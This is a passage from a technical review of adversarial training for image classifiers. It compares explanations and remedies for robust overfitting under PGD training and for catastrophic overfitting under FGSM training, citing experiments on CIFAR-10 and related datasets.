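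The penalty applies to every training image, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the hard ones. Co-teaching, another method in the same comparison, is more informative because it tries to leave out examples with doubtful labels. It trains two networks together, and each selects examples for the other. AutoAttack accuracy fell only from 49.6% to 48.5%, so discarding suspect examples also prevented most of the overfitting. Dong and colleagues attribute co-teaching's lower accuracy to the loss of training data.

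Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2022), in *A3T*, blame a different group of hard examples, the training images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. An attack normally pushes an image toward and over the decision boundary. If the image is already on the wrong side, the same attack pushes it farther from the boundary. Suppose the boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, and the point (0.4, 0.4) belongs above it. With ε = 0.05, the usual attack moves the point to (0.35, 0.35). A3T instead attacks the network's predicted label, which moves the point to (0.45, 0.45), and then trains on the correct label. Altinisik and colleagues prove that, for linear models, this never leaves the point farther from the boundary than the usual attack. They report better generalization, but robustness only comparable to that of leading methods, so it is unclear how much of the late rise in robust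 error these misclassified images account for.

### Examples whose loss is already low

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that training examples with a low adversarial loss cause robust overfitting. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 0 to 10/255 and counted the training examples in each range of loss. At small budgets, where the network did not overfit, most examples had a low loss. At large budgets, where it overfit, the losses were much more spread out, with many examples at both ends. The cause could be the high-loss examples, which were rare in the runs without overfitting, or the low-loss examples, which are unexpected because a strong attack should produce high losses.

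To decide between these, Yu and colleagues trained at ε = 8/255 with part of the data removed. Removing low-loss examples from the start of training onward prevented robust overfitting, while removing high-loss examples from epoch 100 onward did not. Most of the overfitting came from examples whose loss became low only after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, rather than from those whose loss was already low.

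This brings the two explanations much closer together. An example whose loss is high before epoch 100 and low afterwards is a hard one that the network eventually learned to fit, which is very close to what Dong and colleagues call memorization. This is also consistent with the finding that the 10,000 easiest images cause no overfitting, because their loss is probably low from early on. However, the experiment drops an example from training whenever its loss is low enough, so the network can't fit anything very closely. The result is ambiguous because almost any theory of overfitting would predict an improvement under those conditions.

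Removing high-loss examples did not prevent overfitting, which is harder to reconcile with the label explanation. If a limited number of ambiguous images caused the overfitting, leaving them out should have helped, as co-teaching did. The results may differ because Yu and colleagues removed high-loss examples only from epoch 100 onward.

Leaving out examples also shrinks the training set, so Yu and colleagues keep the low-loss examples but raise their loss. They call this minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT). On CIFAR-10 they set the threshold for low loss at 1.5. Cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class, so the low-loss examples are the attacked images with p above about 22%. The network may still get many of these wrong. Higher thresholds reduced robustness, and some made training collapse.

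They tried two versions. Loss scaling scales the loss of each low-loss example up to the threshold, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate for that example. Weight perturbation shifts the network's parameters in a direction that raises the loss on these examples, then trains the shifted network. The table gives robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Training method | 20-step PGD, best (%) | 20-step PGD, final (%) | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, final (%) |
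|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 52.29 | 44.43 | 47.99 | 42.08 |
| MLCAT, loss scaling | 56.90 | 56.87 | 28.12 | 26.93 |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | 58.48 | 57.65 | 50.70 | 50.32 |

Loss scaling made the network far less robust to AutoAttack than plain PGD training did, although it appeared to almost eliminate robust overfitting when tested with PGD alone. Yu and colleagues expected this because loss scaling makes networks vulnerable to attacks that rescale their outputs, and they included it only to test their explanation. But the small gap under AutoAttack is poor support for that explanation, because a network with so little robustness has less of it to lose. Weight perturbation is better evidence because it improved accuracy under both attacks.

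*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) combined temporal ensembling, which targets overconfident labels, with MLCAT with weight perturbation, which targets low-loss examples. Adding temporal ensembling did not improve the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the combination behaved much like MLCAT alone. Temporal ensembling may have had little overconfidence left to remove. Under MLCAT, the network gave the correct class an average probability of only about 0.4 on training data at epoch 200, and only 20% of training examples had a loss below 0.5. Remedies for separate causes should work better together, so this result suggests that both act on the same process, though each might also have reached the limit of what this network and dataset allow.

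### The learning rate and non-robust features

Neither explanation accounts for why a lower learning rate should trigger memorization. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, treat adversarial training as a game between the attack and the optimizer. At a high learning rate the two stay in balance, and robust accuracy levels off on both training and test images. A lower rate lets the optimizer make finer local adjustments to the decision boundary, and the attack can no longer find perturbations that work on the training images. Wang and colleagues lowered the learning rate at several different points in training, and robust overfitting followed immediately each time but did not occur when they never lowered it.

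In their account, the network then memorizes non-robust features. These are patterns that help to predict the class of ordinary images but that a perturbation within the budget can reverse. Memorizing them could harm test robustness as follows:

1. Before the learning rate drops, the attack adds a faint dog-like pattern to a training image of a cat, and the network labels it a dog.
2. After the drop, the network learns to label this perturbed image a cat. It now associates the dog-like pattern with cats.
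3. At test time, an attacker only has to strengthen the dog-like pattern already present in a photograph of a dog to make the network label it a cat.

Wang and colleagues tested the memorization step by collecting adversarial examples that fooled the network at epoch 60 and showing them to the same network after epoch 150. The later network classified fewer than 25% of them correctly without a drop in the learning rate and most of them correctly with one, but the drop did not benefit test robustness. They also added non-robust features to the clean images before adversarial training. Test robustness fell more when these features were stronger, and fell much less if the learning rate stayed constant.

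The class-confusion results are the most distinctive evidence, because the other explanations do not predict them. If the account is right, the more often the network mistook cats for dogs on training images before the learning rate drop, the more its dog-to-cat errors on test images should increase afterwards, and the same should hold for other pairs of classes. Wang and colleagues found that this correlation rose steadily after the drop but stayed close to zero in a run with a constant learning rate. Similarity between classes would not explain the difference, because it would affect both runs. The confusion matrix, which records how often attacked images of each class receive each label, also became more symmetric. Test-time adversarial examples contained fewer and fewer features of the class the network mistook them for, as the third step of the account implies.

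Wei and colleagues also look for the cause in relations between classes, specifically in features that several classes share.

Robust overfitting doesn't require a sudden drop in the learning rate, since Rice and colleagues saw robust error on SVHN rise before any drop. But their starting rate was already low, so the result is still consistent with an explanation based on finer local adjustments. Wang and colleagues varied the size of the drop at epoch 100 and found that larger drops led to more overfitting.

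More surprisingly, they found that robust overfitting increased with the perturbation budget up to about 10/255 and then decreased. They suggest that a weak attack adds few non-robust features to memorize, while a very strong one prevents the optimizer from memorizing them. However, networks trained at very large budgets may also have little robustness to lose.

The remedy, ReBAT, is meant to restore the balance after the learning rate drops. It uses a smaller drop and penalizes disagreement between the current network and a running average of its past weights. ReBAT++ also trains with a larger budget after the drop. The table compares both with earlier remedies on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, all under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. One of these is adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which shifts the parameters to raise the loss on all examples, whereas MLCAT uses only those with a low loss.

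| Training method | Best checkpoint (%) | Final checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 47.51 | 42.31 |
| PGD with temporal ensembling | 50.12 | 49.09 |
| AWP | 50.09 | 49.85 |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | 50.70 | 50.32 |
| ReBAT | 51.13 | 51.22 |
| ReBAT++ | 51.49 | 51.39 |

ReBAT++ had lower clean accuracy than ReBAT at the end of training (78.9% against 81.9%). The differences among the remedies are small compared with each one's gain over the final checkpoint of plain PGD training. All of them gain about 3 to 4 percentage points over the best checkpoint of plain PGD training, which early stopping would find.

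ReBAT combines several changes, so we can't tell from its accuracy figures which mechanism is at work. Wang and colleagues also repeated the class-confusion measurements. The strong correlation between opposite errors disappeared, and test-time adversarial examples again needed a fair amount of the other class's features to succeed. Longer training also stopped being harmful. With CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, extending ReBAT from 200 to 500 epochs raised final AutoAttack accuracy from 50.2% to 51.3%.

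### Curvature and noise in a PAC-Bayes bound

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, also start from the learning rate, but look at the shape of the loss around the network's parameters. The loss is sharp, or highly curved, if a small change in the parameters raises it steeply. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes this curvature, and its largest eigenvalues give the curvature in the sharpest directions.

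Stochastic gradient descent uses a random batch of examples for each update, so a different sequence of batches would have produced slightly different parameters. Xu and Zhang describe these possible parameters by a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean m and covariance Σ. A PAC-Bayes bound then gives an upper limit, valid with a chosen probability, on the average robust loss that networks drawn from this distribution would have on new data:

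average robust loss on new data ≤ L̂(θ₀) + g·u + ½uᵀHu + ½Tr(HΣ) + ‖m‖²/(2βτ²) + Tr(Σ)/(2βτ²) − ln det(Σ)/(2β) + R + C

Here θ₀ is a reference point near the current parameters, u = m − θ₀, and g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the robust training loss at θ₀. The bound also uses a prior, a distribution chosen without looking at the data. Xu and Zhang use one centred on zero with variance τ² in every direction. The positive constant β sets the weight of the terms that compare the two distributions.

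| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| L̂(θ₀) | Robust training loss at the reference point |
| g·u | Change in loss due to the slope between the reference point and the mean |
| ½uᵀHu | Further change due to curvature over the same distance |
| ½Tr(HΣ) | Curvature-weighted variance: extra loss because random batches scatter the parameters in curved directions |
| ‖m‖²/(2βτ²) | Penalty for a mean far from zero, where the prior is centred |
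| Tr(Σ)/(2βτ²) | Penalty for a large total spread |
| −ln det(Σ)/(2β) | Penalty for a very narrow distribution |
| R | Error from approximating the loss by a quadratic curve |
| C | Everything that does not depend on m or Σ, such as the number of training examples and the chosen confidence level |

Training with learning rate η and momentum κ is stable in this model only if every eigenvalue of H is below 2(1 + κ)/η. With κ = 0.9, the limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001. A high rate therefore keeps the network out of sharply curved regions. Xu and Zhang also argue that a network can't reach a very low adversarial loss without large eigenvalues in a few directions, so the optimizer tends to move into sharper regions once a lower learning rate raises the limit.

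They measured these quantities while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. When the learning rate first dropped, the curvature-weighted variance fell sharply, because smaller updates scatter the parameters less, and robust test error fell too. Over the next 50 epochs, the top eigenvalues quadrupled and the gradient noise doubled. The curvature-weighted variance rose again, along with robust test error. The penalty for a narrow distribution jumped at each drop in the learning rate and then stayed roughly constant, so it doesn't explain the gradual rise in test error.

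In standard training, the top eigenvalues also rose after the first drop, but they fell almost to zero after the second. AWP held down both curvature and gradient noise, but it also left the training loss high. Xu and Zhang suggest that it may penalize curvature too heavily, and they propose relaxing the penalty in the directions that capture robust features. Dong and colleagues provide some independent evidence that curvature matters. Among the four complexity measures they compared, the flatness of the loss with respect to the weights was the most reliable guide to the robust generalization gap.

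But curvature may be a smaller part of the explanation than this suggests. Once training has settled at a given learning rate, the model gives the following value for a direction with eigenvalue λ, parameter variance σ² and gradient noise γ:

λσ² = ηγ / [(1 − κ)(2 − ηλ/(1 + κ))]

With λ = 10 and γ = 1, cutting η from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces λσ² from 0.68 to 0.051. If λ then rises to 40 and γ to 2, matching the measured proportions, λσ² rises to 0.112. Doubling the noise γ alone would raise it to 0.103, so the noise causes most of the rise in this formula. Curvature adds little because sharper directions also pull the parameters back more strongly, which cancels most of its direct effect. The balance could be different in the more complicated calculation that Xu and Zhang use for the period just after each drop in η.

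At epoch 150, when the learning rate dropped for the second time, the curvature-weighted variance fell sharply again, but robust test accuracy continued to decline. The analysis assumes that the loss is roughly quadratic locally and that the Hessian and the noise have the same principal directions. The measurements cover at most the 20 sharpest directions. They track robust overfitting quite well after the first learning rate drop but don't show that curvature causes it.

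### Why the stability bound grows with ε and training time

In *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) study how much the trained network depends on any single training example. An algorithm is stable if replacing one example barely changes the result. The expected gap between training and test loss is at most the largest expected change in loss from such a replacement.

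The simplest version of their proof assumes that the loss is convex in the parameters, that it changes by at most L per unit change in them, and that the learning rate is small enough. It compares two training runs on n examples that differ in only one, with the same sequence of updates:

1. Suppose both runs use the same example for an update. The worst perturbation may differ between the two networks. Each perturbed input lies within ε of the original, so the two inputs can be up to 2ε apart.
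2. The gradient changes by at most L_z per unit change in the input. The two gradients can therefore differ by an extra 2L_zε, even when the networks have almost the same parameters.
3. An update with learning rate η can thus move the two networks apart by up to 2ηL_zε.
4. On average, one update in n uses the example that differs. This can add up to 2ηL, which comes to 2ηL/n per update.
5. After T updates, the expected distance between the networks is at most ηT(2L_zε + 2L/n). Multiplying by L turns this into a limit on the difference in loss:

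generalization gap ≤ 2LηT(L_zε + L/n)

The part with L/n also applies to standard training and shrinks as the dataset grows. The part with ε applies only to adversarial training, does not shrink with more data, and increases with every update. It comes from the same jump in the worst perturbation that Dong and colleagues used to explain why PGD training failed on random labels.

Longer training also reduces the optimization error, so there is a best time to stop. In theory, this is T* = D/(η√(2LL_zε + 2L²/n)), where D is the initial distance from the optimum, so the best stopping time is earlier when the perturbation budget ε is larger. The constants are unknown for real networks, so Xiao and colleagues recommend using a validation set instead. In their theory, averaging the weights over training also halves the bound on the generalization gap.

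To match the theory, Xiao and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN at a fixed learning rate of 0.01, with budgets from 2/255 to 10/255. Robust test accuracy fell during training, faster at larger budgets. They also prove that for some loss functions the distance between the two networks must grow at least in proportion to ε√T. The measured decline in accuracy was closer to proportional to T for small budgets and to √T for large ones, and they do not explain the difference.

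The bound does not explain the timing of robust overfitting. With a varying learning rate, ηT becomes the sum of the rates over all updates. On the standard 200-epoch schedule, about 95% of that sum accumulates before the learning rate first drops. The bound should therefore grow fastest before robust overfitting begins and very slowly afterwards. It is only an upper limit, so the experiments do not contradict it, but something else has to explain why robust overfitting begins so late. The convexity assumption is also unrealistic for deep networks. Xiao and colleagues prove a similar bound without it, but only for learning rates that shrink steadily.

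### When overfitting is harmless

A network can also fit noisy training data perfectly and still do about as well as possible on new data. Theorists call this benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Arora, 2024) proves that it can happen in adversarial training too.

Their data come from two classes, each a cloud of points around its own centre, on opposite sides of the origin. Let s be the distance from the origin to each centre, and let a share ρ of the labels be wrong. They train a network with two layers, of which only the first changes, on n examples with d features each. The attacks use the ℓ2 norm. Under their conditions, the network eventually classifies every attacked training example in line with its label, including the wrong labels. Its robust test error is at most

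ρ + 2 exp(−cλs² [(s/C)√(n/d) − ε/s]²)

where c and C are constants and λ describes how tightly the clouds concentrate. No classifier can be expected to do much better than ρ when that share of the labels is wrong. The term in square brackets compares the strength of the signal with the relative strength of the attack. The result applies only while this term is not negative. As ε approaches that limit, the term goes to zero and the bound becomes useless. If ε is at least s, no classifier can have a robust error below 50%.

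The theorem needs several other conditions, the strictest being that d is much larger than n², up to constants and a logarithm. CIFAR-10 is far from meeting this condition, with 3,072 values per image (d) and 50,000 training images (n). According to the paper, the theorem doesn't contradict robust overfitting because it applies only to a particular kind of data and limited attacks. The paper also cites experiments in which overfitting didn't occur at small budgets.

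Wang, Zhang and Arora also trained two-layer networks on synthetic data with 100 training examples, 500 to 1,500 features and 10% wrong labels. Robust training loss went to zero, and robust test error converged to about 10%. Larger budgets, more features and weaker signals all increased the test error. They report the same trends on MNIST, which does not meet the theorem's assumptions. An earlier paper claimed to have shown benign overfitting in adversarially trained linear models, but they question the claim because the paper did not establish that the robust training error was small.

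This theory and the stability bound can both be right. The bound allows the generalization gap to grow with training time, while the benign-overfitting theorem identifies data on which test error stays low however long training continues. Together they imply that memorization alone doesn't explain robust overfitting, and that the memorized examples must also affect the network's predictions on other images, as they do in the account based on non-robust features.

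### Which explanations fit together

The first three explanations are largely compatible. At a low learning rate, the network can fit hard adversarial examples, so their loss falls from high to low, but some of what it learns from them causes errors on test images. Dong and colleagues emphasize the labels, Yu and colleagues the change in loss, and Wang and colleagues the learning rate and the features. The curvature explanation may describe the same process in terms of the parameters. Stability theory adds a reason why adversarial training is more sensitive to individual examples than standard training, but it doesn't predict when robust overfitting starts.

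The explanations differ on what makes memorization harmful. If overconfident labels cause the harm, softening the labels of only the hardest images should prevent most of the overfitting, and softening the same number of easy ones should have little effect. If false associations with non-robust features cause it, every successful remedy should also remove the correlation between opposite class errors, as ReBAT does. Temporal ensembling and MLCAT would be good tests because neither targets these associations directly. A remedy that prevented overfitting but left the correlation intact would suggest that the correlation is only a side effect.

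For a given number of updates, the stability bound is higher at a high constant learning rate than at a low one, whereas the balance and curvature explanations predict more overfitting at the low rate. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, networks did not overfit while the rate stayed at its initial level, but Xiao and colleagues saw robust accuracy decline at a constant 0.01. These results favour the balance and curvature explanations, although comparing several constant rates in one setup would be more convincing.

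Curvature is harder to isolate because AWP both flattens the loss and keeps the network from fitting its training data. Xu and Zhang's proposed selective penalty could separate the two effects. If a network reached a low robust training loss with little growth in curvature or gradient noise and still overfitted, curvature would be at most a symptom. Their theory suggests that the penalty may only partly prevent such growth, since a low adversarial loss requires some sharp directions.

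The balance explanation predicts the decline in overfitting at budgets above 10/255, while the stability bound gives no reason to expect it. The decline doesn't rule out the label explanation, however, because the network may be unable to memorize such difficult examples, much as plain PGD training could not fit random labels. Measuring how many hard training examples the network has fitted at each budget would help test this. If it fits just as many at 16/255 as at 10/255 but overfits less, that would be evidence against the label explanation.

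*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* argues that none of the usual explanations identifies a fundamental flaw in adversarial training. In its alternative, BETA-AT, the attack maximizes the amount by which a wrong class outscores the correct one, while the optimizer still minimizes the cross-entropy loss. BETA-AT stayed robust to the end of training. If the objective is the real cause of robust overfitting, BETA-AT should work even when the network fits its hard training examples as closely as it does under PGD training. If the network fits them less closely, BETA-AT may be another way to limit memorization.

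## Single-step training and sudden loss of robustness

Catastrophic overfitting can destroy a network's robustness within one epoch, whereas robust overfitting develops over many. It mostly affects training with single-step attacks such as FGSM, which developers use because they take little compute. Each update uses one gradient to build the perturbation and another to change the weights, so an epoch takes about as much compute as two epochs of standard training, compared with about eight for 7-step PGD.

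In a typical example from *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 16/255. At its best checkpoint, the model's accuracy was 34.3% under FGSM and 26.0% under 10-step PGD. By the end of training, it was 76.6% under FGSM and zero under PGD. Clean accuracy had risen from 54.7% to 80.8%, so a developer tracking only clean and FGSM accuracy would have thought training was going very well.

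### Safe at the end of the step but not on the way

FGSM treats the loss as if it rose at a constant rate along the whole step. A one-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. Let s be the fraction of the step taken, so that s = 0 is the clean image and s = 1 is the image used in training. Let m be the margin by which the correct class outscores the others, so the network is wrong when m is negative. Suppose the margin is linear in one network, m = 1 − 0.6s, and curved in another, m = 1 − 6s + 6s².

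| Fraction of the step (s) | Margin, straight curve | Margin, bent curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | −0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | −0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | −0.13 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

With the loss ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), the training loss at s = 1 is 0.51 for the straight curve and 0.31 for the bent one. FGSM training therefore favours the bent curve, even though its highest loss along the step is 0.97, compared with 0.51 for the straight one. PGD with steps a quarter as long fools the network with the bent curve on the first step and reaches the point of highest loss on the second. Once the curve has bent, FGSM no longer produces difficult examples, and the network is in effect training on clean images.

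Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, measured a similar curve in a real network trained at ε = 8/255. After the collapse, its accuracy was still high with an FGSM step of 6/255 but dropped sharply when they shortened the step to 2/255. Real images have thousands of dimensions, and PGD can change direction between steps, so some of the perturbations it finds will not lie on this line.

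### Random starts, gradient alignment and larger noise

In 2020, Wong and colleagues found that a small change could make FGSM training work, though researchers had long dismissed it as ineffective. They trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested it using 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Starting perturbation | FGSM step size | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 0.0 |
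| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 42.4 |
| Random | 8/255 | 44.0 |
| Random | 10/255 | 46.1 |
| Random | 16/255 | 0.0 |

From a zero start, FGSM changes nearly every pixel by exactly ε, so the network never trains on intermediate changes. A random start adds them, but a step of 2ε removes them again by moving every pixel to the edge of the allowed range, wherever it started. With that step size, the network suddenly lost its robustness.

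In Wong and colleagues' experiments, 7-step PGD training reached 50.7% robust accuracy, 4.6 points better than the best FGSM result with the same accelerated schedule. They nevertheless describe random-start FGSM as being as effective as PGD training, which took 69 minutes instead of 12. A check on MNIST, where they could compute the exact worst case for a small network, showed that the robustness from FGSM training was real. FGSM and PGD training gave verified accuracies of 96.8% and 96.7% at ε = 0.1.

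Random starts are less reliable at larger budgets. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) reports that a Wide ResNet-28-10 trained with random starts on CIFAR-10 had 35.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 and zero at 12/255. A separate table lists zero accuracy under PGD for the same method at 8/255. The two results at 8/255 are very unlikely to come from the same networks, so whether training collapses at that budget probably depends on the details of the run.

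GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, penalizes curvature directly. It adds the term 1 − cos(∇x L(x), ∇x L(x + η)) to the loss, where η is random noise within the budget. This term is zero when the gradients at the two points have the same direction and grows as the angle between them increases. In the one-dimensional example, GradAlign discourages the bent curve because it slopes in opposite directions at its two ends.

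The extra gradients take a lot of time to compute. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than 20 methods using the same networks and training settings. GradAlign took 2.8 times as long as plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images, it took about 10 hours, compared with 8 hours for PGD training. GradAlign can also fail. All three runs collapsed in Zhao and colleagues' experiments at 16/255, although Mehouachi and Jabari report 26.2% accuracy under PGD at the same budget with a different network.

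N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues introduced in 2022, returns to random starting noise, but draws it from a range wider than ε and doesn't clip the final perturbation to the budget. The network therefore trains on a wider variety of perturbations, some larger than any it will face in testing. N-FGSM takes about as much compute as FGSM. In Pan and Yao's comparison, its AutoAttack accuracy was 47.8%, compared with 48.0% for GradAlign.

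### Overfitting to the size of the step

Teymourian and colleagues call the bent curve "epsilon overfitting", meaning that the network does well at the perturbation sizes it trained on and badly at others. They blame training perturbations that are large and vary too little in size or direction. Their remedy, SORA, varies the perturbation size and shortens the step when the loss curves too much.

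The rule for the step size comes from treating the loss as quadratic along the step. If the slope falls from 1 at the start to v after a step of length α, it reaches zero, and the loss its maximum, at α/(1 − v). The margins in the one-dimensional example follow the same arithmetic. The bent curve has slopes of −6 and +6 at its two ends, so v = −1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, the worst point on the curve. SORA applies this to whole batches:

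1. Add random noise of up to ε to each image and compute the gradient g of the loss there.
2. Move each pixel along the sign of its gradient, p, by a random amount between zero and α*.
3. Compute the gradient at the new point, as training has to do anyway, and update the network. Extending this calculation back to the image gives a second input gradient, g′.
4. Compute the slope ratio p·g′/‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g, and add it to a running average, v.
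5. For the next batch, set α* to 0.02/(1 − v), but no more than 2ε. If v reaches 1, use 2ε.

At ε = 8/255, α* reaches this limit whenever v is above about 0.68. If v falls to zero, α* drops to 0.02, or about 5/255. On CIFAR-10, α* stayed at the limit for all but a few early batches, so the adaptive part of the method had almost no effect. On PathMNIST, a set of small medical images of tissue, the method adjusted the step repeatedly, and SORA also had its largest advantage on this dataset. The table gives results for a pre-activation ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255.

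| Method | PathMNIST, clean (%) | PathMNIST, AutoAttack (%) | ImageNet-100, clean (%) | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5 | 0.4 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| N-FGSM | 74.9 | 1.9 | 49.4 | 15.5 |
| SORA | 84.9 | 35.5 | 57.3 | 18.6 |

Teymourian and colleagues kept SORA's settings fixed and used the best published settings for its competitors, which the original researchers had chosen for other datasets. This could have exaggerated the gap on PathMNIST. They also searched for better settings, but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without a significant loss on datasets such as CIFAR-10.

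Their ablation on PathMNIST only partly supports the idea that variety prevents the collapse. Removing each pixel's random step size barely changed accuracy under 10-step PGD (45.6% to 45.4%), while removing the rule for choosing α* reduced it to 17.2%. Matching the step to the curvature mattered far more than varying it from pixel to pixel, at least on this dataset.

### Concentrated gradients and the ℓp step

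Mehouachi and Jabari started from the observation that catastrophic overfitting is common in ℓ∞ training and rare in ℓ2 training. An ℓ2 step is proportional to the gradient, while FGSM moves every pixel equally, including those where the gradient is close to zero and its sign means little. They measure how widely a gradient spreads over the pixels with a participation ratio:

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)²

PR₁ ranges from 1, when only one entry of the gradient is nonzero, to the number of pixel values d, when all entries have the same magnitude. It is 4 for g = (1, 1, 1, 1) and about 1.06 for g = (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The cosine of the angle between the gradient and the FGSM step is √(PR₁/d), which is 1 for the first of these gradients and about 0.51 for the second. During FGSM training, PR₁ dropped sharply as the network lost its robustness.

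Their remedy replaces the FGSM step with

δ = ε · sign(g) · (|g|/‖g‖_q)^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

At p = 2 the step is proportional to the gradient, and as p grows it approaches the FGSM step. For the concentrated gradient above, each small component moves 1% as far as the large one at p = 2, 22% as far at p = 4 and 86% as far at p = 32. No fixed p worked well. On CIFAR-10, networks with p of 32 or more eventually collapsed, while those with p of 2 or 4 were not very robust. The adaptive version therefore chooses p for each image, aiming to reduce the angle between step and gradient by a set proportion, usually 1% to 10%.

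The table shows AutoAttack accuracy for a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three seeds.

| ε | FGSM (%) | Random-start FGSM (%) | N-FGSM (%) | Adaptive ℓp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 59.8 | 62.1 |
| 8/255 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 41.7 | 42.4 |
| 12/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.2 | 32.1 |
| 16/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.5 | 25.9 |

Mehouachi and Jabari also tested their method under Pan and Yao's protocol, with a ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255. The ℓp step alone reached 46.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, using 1.02 times the compute of FGSM training. N-FGSM scored slightly higher in the same benchmark, at 47.8%, so the ℓp step's lead over N-FGSM in the table above may not carry over to other networks and schedules. Adding a noisy start and a penalty for changing the network's output during the step, both taken from other methods, raised accuracy to 49.6% and compute to 1.42 times that of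 FGSM training.

As a control, Mehouachi and Jabari kept the two additions but went back to the FGSM step. One of the three seeds collapsed. Its validation accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 47% to 16% at epoch 37, and its best earlier checkpoint reached only 39.2% under AutoAttack. The other two seeds averaged 49.3%. When FGSM training doesn't collapse, the ℓp step adds only about 0.3 points of robust accuracy and 3 points of clean accuracy, so its main benefit would have to be stability. The evidence for that is weak, since FGSM collapsed in one of three runs and the ℓp step in none of three. On CIFAR-100, the ℓp step on its own also collapsed late in training, after the checkpoint selected by validation, and Mehouachi and Jabari recommend a stronger adjustment for that dataset.

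### Perturbations that give away the label

FGSM uses the correct label to calculate its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. Zhao and colleagues argue that the collapsed network uses this information instead of resisting the attack. They compare this behavior to a backdoor, in which an attacker plants a pattern in some of the training data so that the network gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears.

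After a ResNet-18 suddenly lost its robustness on CIFAR-100, it classified 47.4% of FGSM-perturbed test images correctly but only 39.4% of clean ones. This suggests that the perturbation helps to identify the class, since an attack should not otherwise make images easier to classify.

Zhao and colleagues then tried to remove the pattern. They kept a running average of each class's perturbation directions and rewarded the network when new perturbations differed from their class average. With this reward, random-start FGSM at 16/255 no longer collapsed, and final AutoAttack accuracy rose from zero to 14.8%. This fits the backdoor account, but the reward also makes the perturbations more varied, which would help if the problem were lack of variety.

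One of their measurements is harder to interpret. The perturbation directions formed separate clusters for different classes before the collapse, but the clusters overlapped completely afterwards. A strong class-specific trigger should have made the clusters more distinct. They argue that a separate pathway in the network dominates the gradient after the collapse, and that the trigger makes up only a small part of each perturbation.

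If the collapsed network resembles one with a backdoor, methods for removing backdoors might repair it. Zhao and colleagues restored robustness by fine-tuning all the network's weights on clean images for one epoch and then resuming FGSM training, and all three runs in their table were stable at the end. They found some other fine-tuning methods less reliable, and they warn that the collapse tends to recur.

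For a more lasting remedy, they looked at the weights. Collapsed networks had some weights far from the average size for their layer, so they penalized each weight w by

exp(|w − w̄|/w̄ − 10) · |w − w̄|

where w̄ is the layer's average absolute weight. The exponential factor is 1 when the distance from w̄ is ten times w̄, less than 0.01 at five times and about 7 at twelve times, so the penalty falls almost entirely on extreme weights. With it, random-start FGSM at 16/255 stayed stable in all three runs and finished at 15.7% under AutoAttack. Its accuracy under 10-step PGD was 36.2%, so PGD alone would greatly overstate how robust the network was. An ordinary ℓ2 penalty did not prevent the collapse, and clipping the weights prevented it only some of the time.

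### Weight drift

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* examines the collapse within a single epoch, using FGSM training runs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The weights were saved every 100 batches, along with a running average of the weights over roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights stayed at 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout.

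Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones removed 69% to 77% of the robustness but changed the training loss by at most 7.5%. The paper concludes that nothing in the training loss pulls the weights back, so the noise of random batches makes them drift away.

That 7.5% change is probably larger than it seems. The benchmark protocol behind these runs uses label smoothing of 0.4, which moves part of the target probability to the wrong classes. Under the usual definition, this keeps the loss above about 1.44 for ten classes, while uniform guessing gives 2.30. At a loss of 1.8, a 7.5% change is 0.135, or about a sixth of the range between those two values. The loss is still much less sensitive than robustness along this line, but the contrast would probably be smaller with ordinary labels.

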